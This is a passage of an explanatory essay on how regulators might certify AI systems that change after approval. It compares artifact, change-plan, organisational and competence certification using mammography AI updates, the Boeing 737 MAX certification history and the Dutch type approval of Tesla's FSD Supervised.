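# Certifying a competence or certifying an artifact in AI regulation

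## What an approval attaches to when software keeps changing

In many industries, a manufacturer may not sell a product that could injure people until an authority, or an independent body acting for it, has checked the product against written requirements. Cars, aircraft and medical devices all go through some version of this. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020), a glossary from the two organisations that write most international technical standards, calls this checking conformity assessment. EU law uses the term more narrowly, for the procedure by which a provider or an outside body shows that a product meets the legal requirements.

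Approving a product assumes that the version sold next year will be the same as the one examined this year. That assumption is reasonable for a kettle or a brake disc, but a poor one for artificial intelligence. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on its parameters, a large set of numbers that a training process adjusts until the program performs well on example data. Developers can retrain the model at any time, and they usually do.

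Suppose a company holds an approval for a model that reads mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer, and then retrains it on scans from more hospitals. Every parameter now has a different value, but the task is still to turn an image into a cancer risk score. Is this still the model that was approved?

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, a commercial mammography program, on the same 117,709 examinations from the Norwegian screening programme. They already knew which women had later been diagnosed with cancer. According to the company, version 2.1 was trained on data from more clinics and more makes of X-ray machine. Its architecture was also different, so the change went beyond retraining. Version 2.1 has both US clearance and the European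 CE mark.

Each version gives an examination a score from 1 to 10, where 10 means high risk. The newer version did better on average. For the 737 cancers found by screening, the area under the curve (the probability that a randomly chosen examination with cancer scores higher than one without) rose from 0.949 to 0.976. The old version gave 642 of these cancers the top score, and the new version gave it to 689. That net gain of 47 reflects 58 cancers that moved up to the top score and 11 that dropped out of it. For three of the 11, both human readers had independently recorded at least intermediate suspicion. Among 200 interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, the number of top scores barely changed, from 90 to 89, but 23 cancers had moved up to the top score and 24 had dropped out of it. The new version also gave the top score to 963 of the 3,071 women whom radiologists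 had recalled for a false alarm, up from 774 with the old version.

A drop in score from 10 to 9 can matter in practice. In the MASAI trial in Sweden, clinics used version 1.7 to decide how many radiologists would read each examination: two if it scored 10, one if it scored lower. Screening with this approach found cancer at a rate 29% higher than with the standard two readers. Under the same rule, a cancer that scores 9 instead of 10 after an update is read by only one radiologist. Larsen and colleagues think version 2.1 might raise detection further, and the averages support this, but the trial tested version 1.7.

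Independent comparisons between software versions are rare. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) observed that companies regularly release new versions of tuberculosis-screening software and promise small gains with each. They knew of no earlier independent comparison between versions of Lunit INSIGHT CXR, which the World Health Organization recommends.

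### Four objects of approval

Whether the approved thing survives an update depends on what the authority approved. There are four main possibilities.

An approval may apply to one identified version of the software, and lapse or need review when that version changes. This is artifact certification. Car crash tests work this way. Engineers wreck a few cars of one design, and the result covers every car built to that design but no other designs.

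An approval may cover a plan of changes. A building permit, for example, can cover a house and an extension that the owner will add three years later, as long as the builder follows the drawings. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers makers of medical software a similar arrangement in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Along with the device, the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists future changes and how it will test each one. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the manufacturer then needs no new marketing application for each change the plan covers, although other modifications can still require one.

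An approval may apply to an organisation. An auditor who inspects a factory's quality system looks at how staff record defects, who signs off design changes and what happens after a complaint. The resulting certificate belongs to the company and can remain in force when the company's products change.

The regulator may instead have approved a *competence*, an ability to perform a task to a stated standard, which belongs to whatever currently performs the task. A driving licence is a familiar example. An examiner watches somebody drive one car for less than an hour, and that person may then drive other cars for decades on roads the examiner never saw. Drivers don't have to retake the test when they learn something new. This is competence certification, and it works for people partly because human drivers resemble one another in ways that examiners can rely on.

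Standards bodies had distinguished most of the things an approval can attach to before machine learning made it awkward to choose among them. Their shared vocabulary began with product certification for traditional manufactured goods. Its 2020 edition added the term "object of conformity assessment" for whatever the requirements apply to. ISO/IEC's examples include a product, a design, a process, a person, an organisation, or any combination of these. Separate standards govern the bodies that issue each kind of certificate.

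The standard for bodies that certify products is ISO/IEC 17065, *Conformity assessment — Requirements for bodies certifying products, processes and services* (2012). A certificate under it gives assurance that the product meets specified requirements. Schemes differ considerably in how they check this. Some only test a specimen of the type, while others also audit the supplier's quality system and later test samples from the production line and from shops, so product certification already uses some of the methods for certifying organisations. The 2012 edition is close to being replaced. *Conformity assessment* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, presents the final draft of a successor, which is open for public comment until 28 October 2026.

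For organisations, the standard is ISO/IEC 17021-1, *Conformity assessment — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems* (2015). A certificate issued under it shows that a management system conforms to requirements, that the organisation has put the system into effect, and that the system can consistently achieve the organisation's own stated policy and objectives. It is not a finding about any particular product. According to the standard, an audit only samples the system and so cannot guarantee complete conformity. Certifiers enforce the distinction between system and product. In *Use of certification marks*, DNV, a large certification firm, forbids its clients to print a management-system mark on a product or its packaging, because buyers might conclude that the product itself was certified.

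The standard for certifying people is ISO/IEC 17024, *Conformity assessment — General requirements for bodies operating certification of persons* (2026), which appeared in a new edition in March 2026. It defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". A certificate's scope is the jobs or roles that its holder can perform competently, and confidence in the certificate depends on periodic re-assessment. The new edition treats AI as a tool for certification bodies, which may use it, for example, to monitor candidates during an examination. An AI system could not sit the examination itself, because ISO/IEC defines ability as a *person's* capacity to perform a task.

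None of these three standards is written for a plan of future changes, but the general ISO/IEC vocabulary has a distinction that applies. Verification can confirm that a claim about past events or existing results is true, while validation can confirm that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An authority that tests a finished version is doing something like verification. When it approves a plan of changes, it can confirm at most that claims about the updated models are plausible, because those models do not exist yet.

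### How an AI system changes after release

Many discussions start from the locked model, whose parameters stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. A locked language model may still word its answers differently from one run to the next, because such systems usually pick words partly at random. Locking does not limit how often the developer releases new versions or how much each one changes the model.

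The most orderly kind of change is scheduled retraining, in which the developer trains the model again on newer data, perhaps every few months, and releases the result. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour, is cheap enough that a customer may do it without the original developer. For example, a hospital could fine-tune a general language model on its own discharge letters and end up with a model the original developer has never seen.

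Many products contain a model that another company built and runs. If that company replaces the model, every product that uses it changes at once, perhaps without any new code from the firms that sell those products. Those firms can also change a product substantially without changing the model. They can rewrite the prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before the user's question. They can connect the model to new tools, such as a search engine or a patient database, or adjust the filters that block certain inputs and outputs. In an image-reading product, they can change the threshold, the score above which the system flags a scan.

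Continual learning removes the release step altogether, because the model's parameters update automatically from the data it processes in use. Two clinics that start with identical copies on Monday may have different models by Friday, neither of which has gone through release testing.

Finally, the model can stay the same while its surroundings change. A clinic might buy a new scanner, its patients might grow older on average, or a supplier might update the software that sharpens the images.

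### What a matching hash proves

When an approval attaches to a version, someone has to be able to check whether the version in use is the approved one. The standard tool is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters whatever the file's size. Changing a single bit of the file produces an entirely different string, and the function is designed to make it infeasible to find two different files with the same one. An inspector can write the approved file's hash on the certificate and, years later, compare it with the hash of the file on a clinic's machine.

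Retraining produces a new parameter file and therefore a new hash. Fine-tuning does too, but some methods store the adjustments in a small extra file and leave the original unchanged, so an inspector who hashes only the original will miss the change. A replacement underlying model is also a new file, but it sits on the supplier's servers, so the firm that built the product cannot hash it and has to trust the supplier's version name. Changes to prompts, filters and thresholds do not alter the parameter file, so hashing can detect them only if it also covers those texts and settings. That does not work for a live search engine, whose contents change by the minute. A continually learning model has a new hash after every update. Its operator can save and hash snapshots, but they will all differ from the approved file, so comparing hashes cannot distinguish permitted changes from forbidden ones.

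A new hash also does not show how much has changed. Saving the same parameters in another file format changes the hash but leaves the behaviour practically the same.

A matching hash proves that the file is the same, but its performance may have changed since the authority tested it, because performance also depends on the inputs. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier retrospective study in which a mammography AI began to recall about four times as many cases as before because an upgrade to the image-processing software had made a barely visible change to the sharpness of the images. Recalls returned to normal once the operators reset the AI's threshold.

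Upgrades like that are routine. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 British mammography machines and found two to seven versions of the workstation software in use on each model. Clinics had set X-ray doses on the Siemens machines at 80% to 150% of the standard level. The audit shows how much software and settings vary, but it did not run an AI on the images, so it can't show how much harm the variation does.

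*The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* reports a test of models that detect breast cancer from ultrasound measurements of tissue stiffness. The researchers gave the same models data on 385 cases from both the original and the updated imaging software. With the updated software, the area under the curve rose from 0.902 to 0.941 for one model and from 0.872 to 0.934 for another, but fell from 0.894 to 0.847 for a third. Because the models themselves had not changed, their hashes would have been the same before and after the update and could not have revealed these differences in performance.

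The second study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, evaluates version 1.2 of Google's mammography system. On 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, the system caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The team then connected it to live images at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that the team had to recalibrate the system's threshold.

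In both mammography cases, the remedy was to change the system. An approval that froze the threshold along with the parameters would have hindered that change.

### The attraction and the worry of each

When an authority approves a specific version, everyone knows what it examined. The evidence matches the product, and investigators can retrieve the exact file after an accident. But requiring a new review for each improvement can delay fixes. A developer may leave a known fault in place or hold corrections back to submit them together, while the conditions in which the software is used keep changing.

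With a plan of changes, the authority can judge updates before anyone uses them, and the developer can release them without waiting for another review. But a plan covers only the changes its writers foresaw, and many small permitted changes might add up to a model that the authority would have refused if they had been submitted together.

Approving an organisation covers every update, including unplanned ones, and leaves the work to the people who know the software best. But careful procedures can still produce a bad model. Outsiders may never have tested the version in use, and the people who want to sell it decide that it is safe enough.

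Approval of a competence certifies that a system does its job well, which is what patients and passengers care about, and the developer can change anything inside the system as long as that remains true. But an examination samples only a few situations, and the regulator has to assume that the system will perform as well in the rest. An update can improve average performance and still miss eleven cancers that the old version caught, and working out how large a test must be to detect such losses is a separate statistical problem. It is also not always clear who holds the certificate. An authority can take the licence away from a driver who becomes dangerous, since the driver is still the person who passed the test, but after a software update the model that passed may no longer be running anywhere.

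## How aviation certifies aircraft and licenses pilots

Before an airliner carries passengers, authorities approve its design, the company that designed it and the pilots who fly it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does all three. In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves designs and design companies, while national authorities license pilots.

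A regulator approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. The certificate covers every aircraft the manufacturer builds to that design, and its data sheet records the operating limits and the edition of each safety regulation the design meets. This is certification of an artifact, which includes the aircraft's software.

A European company that wants to design airliners also needs a design organisation approval. EASA audits its engineers, its procedures and its internal checks on whether designs meet the rules. The company may then approve minor changes itself, an arrangement that regulators have since tried with software developers. The FAA relies more on delegation, authorising a manufacturer's own employees to make findings on its behalf. Congress has encouraged this delegation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*.

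A pilot's licence comes closest to competence certification, but it isn't enough to fly an airliner. The pilot also needs a type rating, which covers one type of aircraft and requires its own course and test. In the EU, a type rating lapses after a year unless the pilot passes a check, usually in a simulator, where the examiner can simulate an engine failure during take-off. If the authority decides that a new version of an aircraft still belongs to the same type, pilots keep their ratings and only study the differences.

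### How a design change gets approved

Suppose a manufacturer wants to put larger engines on an airliner it already sells. *Changes to Type Certificates*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), sets out the American procedure, and EASA's rules follow much the same scheme.

The manufacturer first classifies the change as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Every other change is major. A minor change can be approved by a method the FAA accepts before the FAA has seen any data on it. For a major change, the applicant must supply data and show that the change and every area it affects comply with the rules.

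The form of the approval depends on who applies. The company that holds the type certificate can apply for an amended certificate. Another firm, such as one that converts passenger aircraft into freighters, applies for a supplemental type certificate, which approves the modification to the original design.

Safety regulations get stricter over the years, so the "changed product rule" (section 21.101 of the US regulations and 21.A.101 of the European ones) determines which edition applies to a change to a certified product. By default, the change and the areas it affects must meet the rules in force on the day of the application. An applicant can use older rules if the FAA finds that the change is not "significant". Older rules can also apply to areas that the change does not affect, and to affected areas where the newer rule would add little safety or be impractical.

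A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. The FAA must consider each change together with the relevant earlier ones. Under eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, the manufacturer must apply for a new certificate if the redesign is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate compliance almost from the beginning, which engineers call a "substantial" change.

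The FAA adopted this scheme in 2000 because incrementally approved changes had added up to significant differences from the original product, according to its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013). Manufacturers were producing fewer new designs and repeatedly modifying old ones.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967. In March 2017 it approved the 737 MAX, the twelfth derivative, as an amendment to the same certificate. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing had been studying a completely new aircraft. After American Airlines turned to Airbus, Boeing chose to remodel the 737 instead, partly to save time and money. Its application listed 201 significant changes from the previous generation: 56 to the airframe, 94 to systems,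 36 to propulsion and 15 to the payload.

The new engines were larger, and the 737 sits low, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wing. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to pitch up. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes MCAS as a way to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. This consistency mattered commercially because Boeing wanted existing 737 pilots to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training.

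MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX in March 2019, killing 346 people on board.

The FAA then asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. It also found that the rule had worked for discrete changes but had not adequately addressed cumulative effects, interactions between systems or human factors.

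The sensor was the same as on the previous generation, and none of the changes affected it, so it fell outside "the change and areas affected by the change". But the new software had made the sensor's failures much more dangerous. The reviewers recommended that certification also cover areas *affecting* a change, which would have included the sensor.

Boeing designed MCAS for high-speed turns, then modified it during development to act at low speeds as well, and it became much more aggressive. Separate groups within the FAA received fragments of information about it, and the reviewers thought that FAA engineers with the full details would probably have demanded further analysis. Nobody designed tests of how crews would cope with MCAS, because Boeing had not identified it as subject to the relevant human-factors rule. The software also did not count towards the decision on whether the aircraft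 needed a new certificate. The FAA's guidance on that decision, *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), concentrated on large structural changes, and the reviewers found that it did not treat changes in software or in the crew's role as substantial.

The aircraft's approval also depended on an assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. If MCAS activated wrongly, it would move the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds, after the stabiliser had moved only about 1.1 degrees. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The reviewers found no study to support it, and a NASA study had found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

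The House committee's report, written by Democratic staff, is much harsher. It accuses Boeing's management of a lack of transparency and the FAA of grossly insufficient oversight, including of Boeing employees doing work it had delegated to them. The committee concluded that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was flawed. The technical reviewers also warned that compliance with every rule does not guarantee safety, but they did not conclude that the system was flawed.

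### Reforms since the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The U.S. Code now requires assumptions about pilot response times to take account of the scientific consensus on what is realistic. The technical reviewers had also urged the FAA to update its rule on analysing system failures, and *System Safety Assessments* (2024) updated it, effective September 2024.

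Reform of the changed product rule has been slower. EPA's *US Changed Product Rule* (2024) notes that Congress has given the FAA three years to issue a final rule. A committee drawn mainly from industry delivered 14 recommendations in FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024). It added 28 more in July 2026 in FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026). The FAA could still accept or reject these proposals.

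The most useful idea in them for AI is the "reference type design", which a group of international authorities proposed. A manufacturer that modifies an aircraft tends to compare it with the version it is modifying. Twelve small changes can each pass that comparison and still add up to a very different aircraft. Under the proposal, the FAA would decide whether the modified aircraft needs a new certificate by comparing it with a fixed reference, a configuration in which every part met the same edition of the rules. A manufacturer could establish a later reference only by showing that the whole aircraft met a later edition. The committee did not generally favour the idea but offered a compromise version in case the FAA adopts it.

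The committee's treatment of software is weaker. It accepts that new software can change what an aircraft does without any physical change. But its examples of changes big enough to require a new certificate are a different number or position of engines, a different rotor layout, and a combination of new rotor blades, 40% more weight and new avionics. A future MCAS would probably still not require a new certificate on its own. The committee also recommends better methods for tracing which areas a change affects, and these might expose such a system sooner.

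### Models that have learned and models that keep learning

Engineers who certify conventional aircraft software trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They cannot trace requirements this way in a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training data and no particular line of code implements "recognise the runway". The FAA acknowledged in its *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* that existing software practices do not cover learning from data.

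The FAA's July 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance calls for different assurance methods for "learned" AI (locked models) and "learning" AI (models with continual learning). Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA believes developers can do the assurance work for learned AI during design and validation, much as they do for other equipment. The FAA is more worried about learning AI. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's warning that such a system may adapt in ways that weaken its "original safety profile". The agency wants to gain experience on experimental aircraft and small drones before it considers airliners. The roadmap is a plan of work and does not create a way to certify either kind of AI.

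EASA has gone further towards rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposed set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and opened it to comment for three months. EASA presents the proposal as aviation's response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposed framework is generic. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to incorporate it into the rules for each branch of aviation, so the first does not by itself let anyone install a model in an aircraft. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) adds that EASA left some techniques, including reinforcement learning and generative models, to a later extension.

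Manufacturers will also need an agreed engineering method. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have been writing one together, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. EUROCAE released a draft for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and slides from the same month gave June 2026 as the target for publication (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). The joint group has scheduled a separate study, due in June 2027, of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning (EUROCAE, *WG-114*).

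Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a model improves by trial and error. A developer can train a model this way and then lock it, so postponing the technique is a different decision from refusing systems that learn in flight. The existing rules pose a more basic obstacle to those systems because they treat software as part of the approved design. A model that updates itself in flight changes that design without anyone classifying the change.

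Even a locked model fits the change procedure badly once its developer retrains it. Engineers can often tell from the drawings that a new seat bracket is a minor change, but they must test a retrained model before they can classify the change, because they can't tell from a list of new parameters whether it behaves appreciably differently. The rule also saves work by leaving unaffected areas alone, but retraining can alter every parameter, so there may be no part of the network that an engineer can safely treat as unaffected.

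### The case for approving a fixed version

The response to the second MAX crash is a good argument for artifact certification. Within three days, the FAA had prohibited MAX flights in the United States. It did not need to examine individual aircraft because they all shared one design. Investigators could trace the repeated nose-down commands to specific features of that design. FAA (2021) lists the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as separate safety issues. A board of independent experts evaluated the redesigned system, and Boeing could then make the same correction to every aircraft.

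Testing, accident investigation and withdrawal all need a fixed version of the software. If a manufacturer and an authority disagree about a test, both can run it and expect the same result. After an accident, investigators can load the exact software and reproduce the fault. The authority then knows which configuration to withdraw, and airlines know whether they have it. If every aircraft in a fleet had been learning separately for a year, investigators might find that the faulty model existed only on the aircraft that crashed, and they could not say which of the others were safe.

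The general safety record also supports type certification. When the technical reviewers reported in 2019, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. Type certification is only part of the reason, since those flights depended on trained pilots, maintenance and air traffic control too.

One drawback of aircraft certification is delay. Boeing applied for approval of the MAX in 2012 and received it in 2017. An application for an airliner expires after five years, and the industry committee says that many significant changes take longer than that. A bigger problem may be that manufacturers have an incentive to keep modifying old designs, because a new aircraft must meet all the current rules, whereas a derivative can keep older ones wherever an exception applies. An AI developer under similar rules could have reason to keep patching an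 approved model with filters and new prompts when a replacement would be safer.

### Examining a machine as a pilot

Aviation can keep the design fixed partly because a pilot can deal with what the designers did not foresee. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a University of Maryland thesis, describes this division of labour in the US Navy. Engineers clear an aircraft as safe for a qualified pilot to fly, while qualifying the pilot depends largely on a commanding officer's trust in that person's judgement when something goes wrong. The engineers' clearance therefore no longer holds if the pilot is removed. The rulemaking committee's addendum accordingly lists a switch from crewed to autonomous operation among the changes that could invalidate an aircraft's certification assumptions.

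Some researchers conclude that autonomous systems should take the pilot's examination. The best-known proposal for adapting human licensing tests to these systems comes from M. L. Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot. She sorts what operators do into skills, rules, knowledge and expertise. Holding an altitude is a skill, and working through the checklist for an engine fire is following rules. Pilots need knowledge and expertise when no checklist fits, for example when both engines fail over a city and they have to choose somewhere to land. An examiner can test skills and rule-following directly in a simulator, but knowledge and expertise are harder to test because nobody has listed the situations that call for them.

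Others would make the licence gradual. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, by Tate, Grier and colleagues, considers military systems whose responses to the same input change as they learn, which makes comprehensive testing impractical or impossible. A later summary from their employer, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), describes a certifier that licenses a system only within limits identified in testing and collects evidence of its dependability throughout development and use. This approach resembles a new driver's restricted licence, and is probably the most workable version of the idea because it does not rely on one examination to prove everything.

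American rules for cars also treat the driver and the vehicle separately, as the World Economic Forum (2018) pointed out, but a self-driving car combines them. Regulators have since begun to compare self-driving cars with a competent human driver. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026), in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, suggest that familiar routines such as driving exams may build more trust than technical checklists. They may well be right, but this is also a reason for caution. People trust a driving test because of long experience with human drivers who passed it, and they could come to trust a machine that passes without it having the abilities that justified that trust.

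The FAA rejects the comparison at a more basic level. In its roadmap, it tells developers to treat AI as a tool, not a human, and places responsibility on the designer and developer. A pilot who fails a check loses the right to fly and perhaps a career, and so has a strong reason to practise. Suspending a model's licence puts no pressure on the model, so any pressure must fall on the company.

Copying creates another difficulty, because a thousand copies of a model share every blind spot, just as every MAX shared MCAS, whereas one pilot's blind spot endangers only that pilot's flights. A pass mark that is good enough for one person may therefore be far too low for a whole fleet. However, a developer could test each new version on thousands of simulated emergencies overnight, while an airline pilot gets a few sessions a year. The developer could also train the model on those emergencies until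 it passed. Pilots practise for their checks too, but examiners have decades of experience of how well that practice carries over to real flights.

A licence for a machine pilot would also have to cover more than the model. A human pilot's type rating depends on the aircraft. Pilots who moved to the MAX kept their ratings even though MCAS had changed how the aircraft could fail. A model that flies an aircraft depends at least as heavily on particular sensors and controls. The authority would have to list them on the licence and, each time the manufacturer replaced one, decide whether to examine the model again.

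## Type approval of Tesla's driver assistance in the Netherlands

Carmakers can remotely update the software in cars they have already sold, so European regulators have had to decide what happens to an approval when the product changes. They certify the vehicle's design and audit the company that updates it. In 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, used this arrangement to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD Supervised, a driver assistance system based on deep learning.

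In the EU, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a new model of car. It applies to the authority of one member state and submits documents and a representative vehicle. The approval covers every car built to that design and is normally valid throughout the EU. RDW, the Dutch authority, issues about 50,000 approvals a year for whole vehicles and components, and it counts a driver assistance system as a component.

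The detailed rules for such systems come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle regulations the EU applies. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. Cars that drive themselves are covered by UN Regulation No 185. Under Regulation 171, the authority audits the manufacturer's documents and safety procedures, tests the car on tracks and public roads, and receives reports once customers are using it. Vehicles are the same type if they do not differ in essentials such as the "system characteristics and design" of the assistance. The approval therefore applies to an artifact, but the definition leaves room for argument about how much that artifact can change.

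### How the rules handle a software update

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) separately governs software updates. It requires an authority to audit the manufacturer's software update management system, the procedures the company uses to record its software versions, work out what an update will affect and deliver it safely. The resulting certificate covers the organisation and lasts at most three years. The manufacturer needs it in addition to approval of the vehicle. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2236* (2022) made this requirement part of EU type approval, on the ground that an update may affect other approved systems in the car. It was phased in, and since 7 July 2026 it has applied to all new complete vehicles.

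Authorities also need to know which approved software a car is running, so the manufacturer assigns an RXSWIN (Rx Software Identification Number) to the software that matters for a particular regulation. In an example from UL, a testing and certification company, the number for steering software under Regulation 79 would begin with "RX79" and continue with the manufacturer's own version number. The equivalent for driver assistance is the R171SWIN. An inspector may be able to read it from the car, but if the car does not store it, the manufacturer must tell the authority which software versions belong to which approvals.

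The manufacturer chooses the RXSWIN, so it identifies software much less strictly than a cryptographic hash does. UL recommends a unique number for each software version, but Regulation 156 requires a new number only if a change leads to an extension of the approval or to a new approval. Two neural networks with different parameters can therefore carry the same RXSWIN if the manufacturer has judged the difference irrelevant to the approval. According to the software firm itemis, the manufacturer must be able to show at any time which versions a number covers, so the exact records are kept by the manufacturer.

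Before releasing an update, the manufacturer has to determine and record whether it affects an approved system or any of the parameters that the authority used to define or approve that system, and whether it adds, alters or enables functions that were absent or switched off when the authority approved the car. The manufacturer also has to record whether entries in the approval file would have to change and whether the earlier test results still cover the car. If the update doesn't affect the approval, the manufacturer can release it under its own audited procedures. If the update does affect it, the manufacturer applies for an extension or a new approval. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, sets out this sequence in a presentation on the regulation.

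The authority then has several options under Regulation 171. If details in the file have changed but appreciable harm is unlikely, it can reissue the affected pages, which is called a revision. It grants an extension if the change requires further tests or inspections, or if any information on the approval form has changed. The R171SWIN is on that form, so a new number requires at least an extension. For a larger change, the authority can require a new approval for the car after consulting the manufacturer.

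As in aviation, the manufacturer classifies the change first. An authority auditing its records may later discover that the manufacturer misclassified an update, but by then customers may have been driving with it for months.

### An exemption for new technology

RDW approved FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026. Electrek (2026) reported that the approval falls under Regulation 171, but the system breaks some of the existing rules. RDW therefore also relied on Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's main law on vehicle approval. Article 39 lets an authority approve new technology that is incompatible with the rules if the applicant shows that it offers at least the same level of safety and environmental protection. Ford already had an Article 39 approval for BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways.

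In June, the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) described the main departures from the rules while considering whether to recognise the Dutch approval. Existing law allows hands-off driving on motorways, but FSD Supervised also allows it elsewhere. The system can adapt its speed to the surrounding traffic when the speed limit is unclear. RDW also had to grant individual exemptions because the rules do not fully fit an "end-to-end" system, which works as a single unit.

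In older driver assistance systems, separate programs keep the car in its lane, change lanes and brake. Regulation 171 follows the same division by requiring the manufacturer to fill in a table with a row for each feature, giving its speed range and the conditions for switching it on. Tesla can fill in each row, but its system has no separate program for each feature, so retraining it to handle roundabouts better could also change how the car overtakes.

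### The evidence and the monitoring

RDW studied the system for more than 18 months. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate in June, RDW staff carried out more than 1,000 test runs. They spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. They also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with FSD Supervised in Europe.

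The main statistical comparison was between test vehicles using the system in Europe and the newest Tesla models without it. Tesla supplied data and an analysis. RDW checked whether the data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and its own data experts reviewed the statistics.

This comparison is difficult because test vehicles and customers' cars may have very different drivers. In Finland, for instance, Tesla's own drivers did the trials. If people like them drove most of the 1.8 million kilometres, they may account for part of any difference in safety. RDW's explanation gives no details of how the analysis dealt with this.

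In April, RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of its strict driver monitoring. By June, it said the system was "at least as safe". This weaker claim is easier to defend and closer to what Article 39 requires.

Both claims rely on the driver. Traficom calls the driver's monitoring and intervention the system's "primary means of risk management". So the approval covers a person and a program working together, and an update can change how the person behaves. Regulation 171 warns that the better a system is, the more drivers will trust it and the less closely they may supervise it. A new version could make fewer mistakes but be no safer if drivers became slower to catch the rest, and tests of the software alone would not detect that change in the drivers.

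After approval, Regulation 171 requires Tesla to notify RDW as soon as practical of any collision in which someone needed medical assistance or an airbag deployed, if the system was switched on or had been within the previous five seconds. Manufacturers must also report on the system's performance at least once a year, though RDW requires monthly reports for now. If the system changes significantly within a reporting period, the report must distinguish between the versions, so RDW should be able to see whether a new one performs worse.

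By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW. That is only about 600 kilometres per car, and RDW did not define "relevant". EVXL's *Dutch Minister Backs RDW On Tesla FSD* (2026) reports that the minister gave the distance as 24 million miles and Tesla gave it as 15 million. The difference is probably a unit error, since 15 million miles is about 24 million kilometres.

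San Vicente's *« Pas d'incidents pertinents »* (2026) reported on 30 November that RDW had still not had to act on any relevant incident. Pitane Blue's *Na 100 miljoen kilometer* (2026) reported Tesla's claim that, over 100 million kilometres in Europe, its cars were considerably less likely to be in a collision with the system on than when people drove them manually. However, drivers choose when to switch the system on, and they may do so on easier roads.

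### Cutting the speed margin from 50% to 10%

Drivers can use FSD Supervised's Speed Offset setting to let the car exceed the speed limit it has detected. The maximum offset was originally 50%, so a driver could allow up to 120 km/h on an 80 km/h road. The car did not constantly drive at that speed because it still adapted to traffic, but the setting made deliberate speeding easy.

According to Traficom, Tesla's reasons for having it are that the system sometimes misreads a speed limit and that a car that keeps strictly to the limit can disrupt traffic when everyone else is driving faster.

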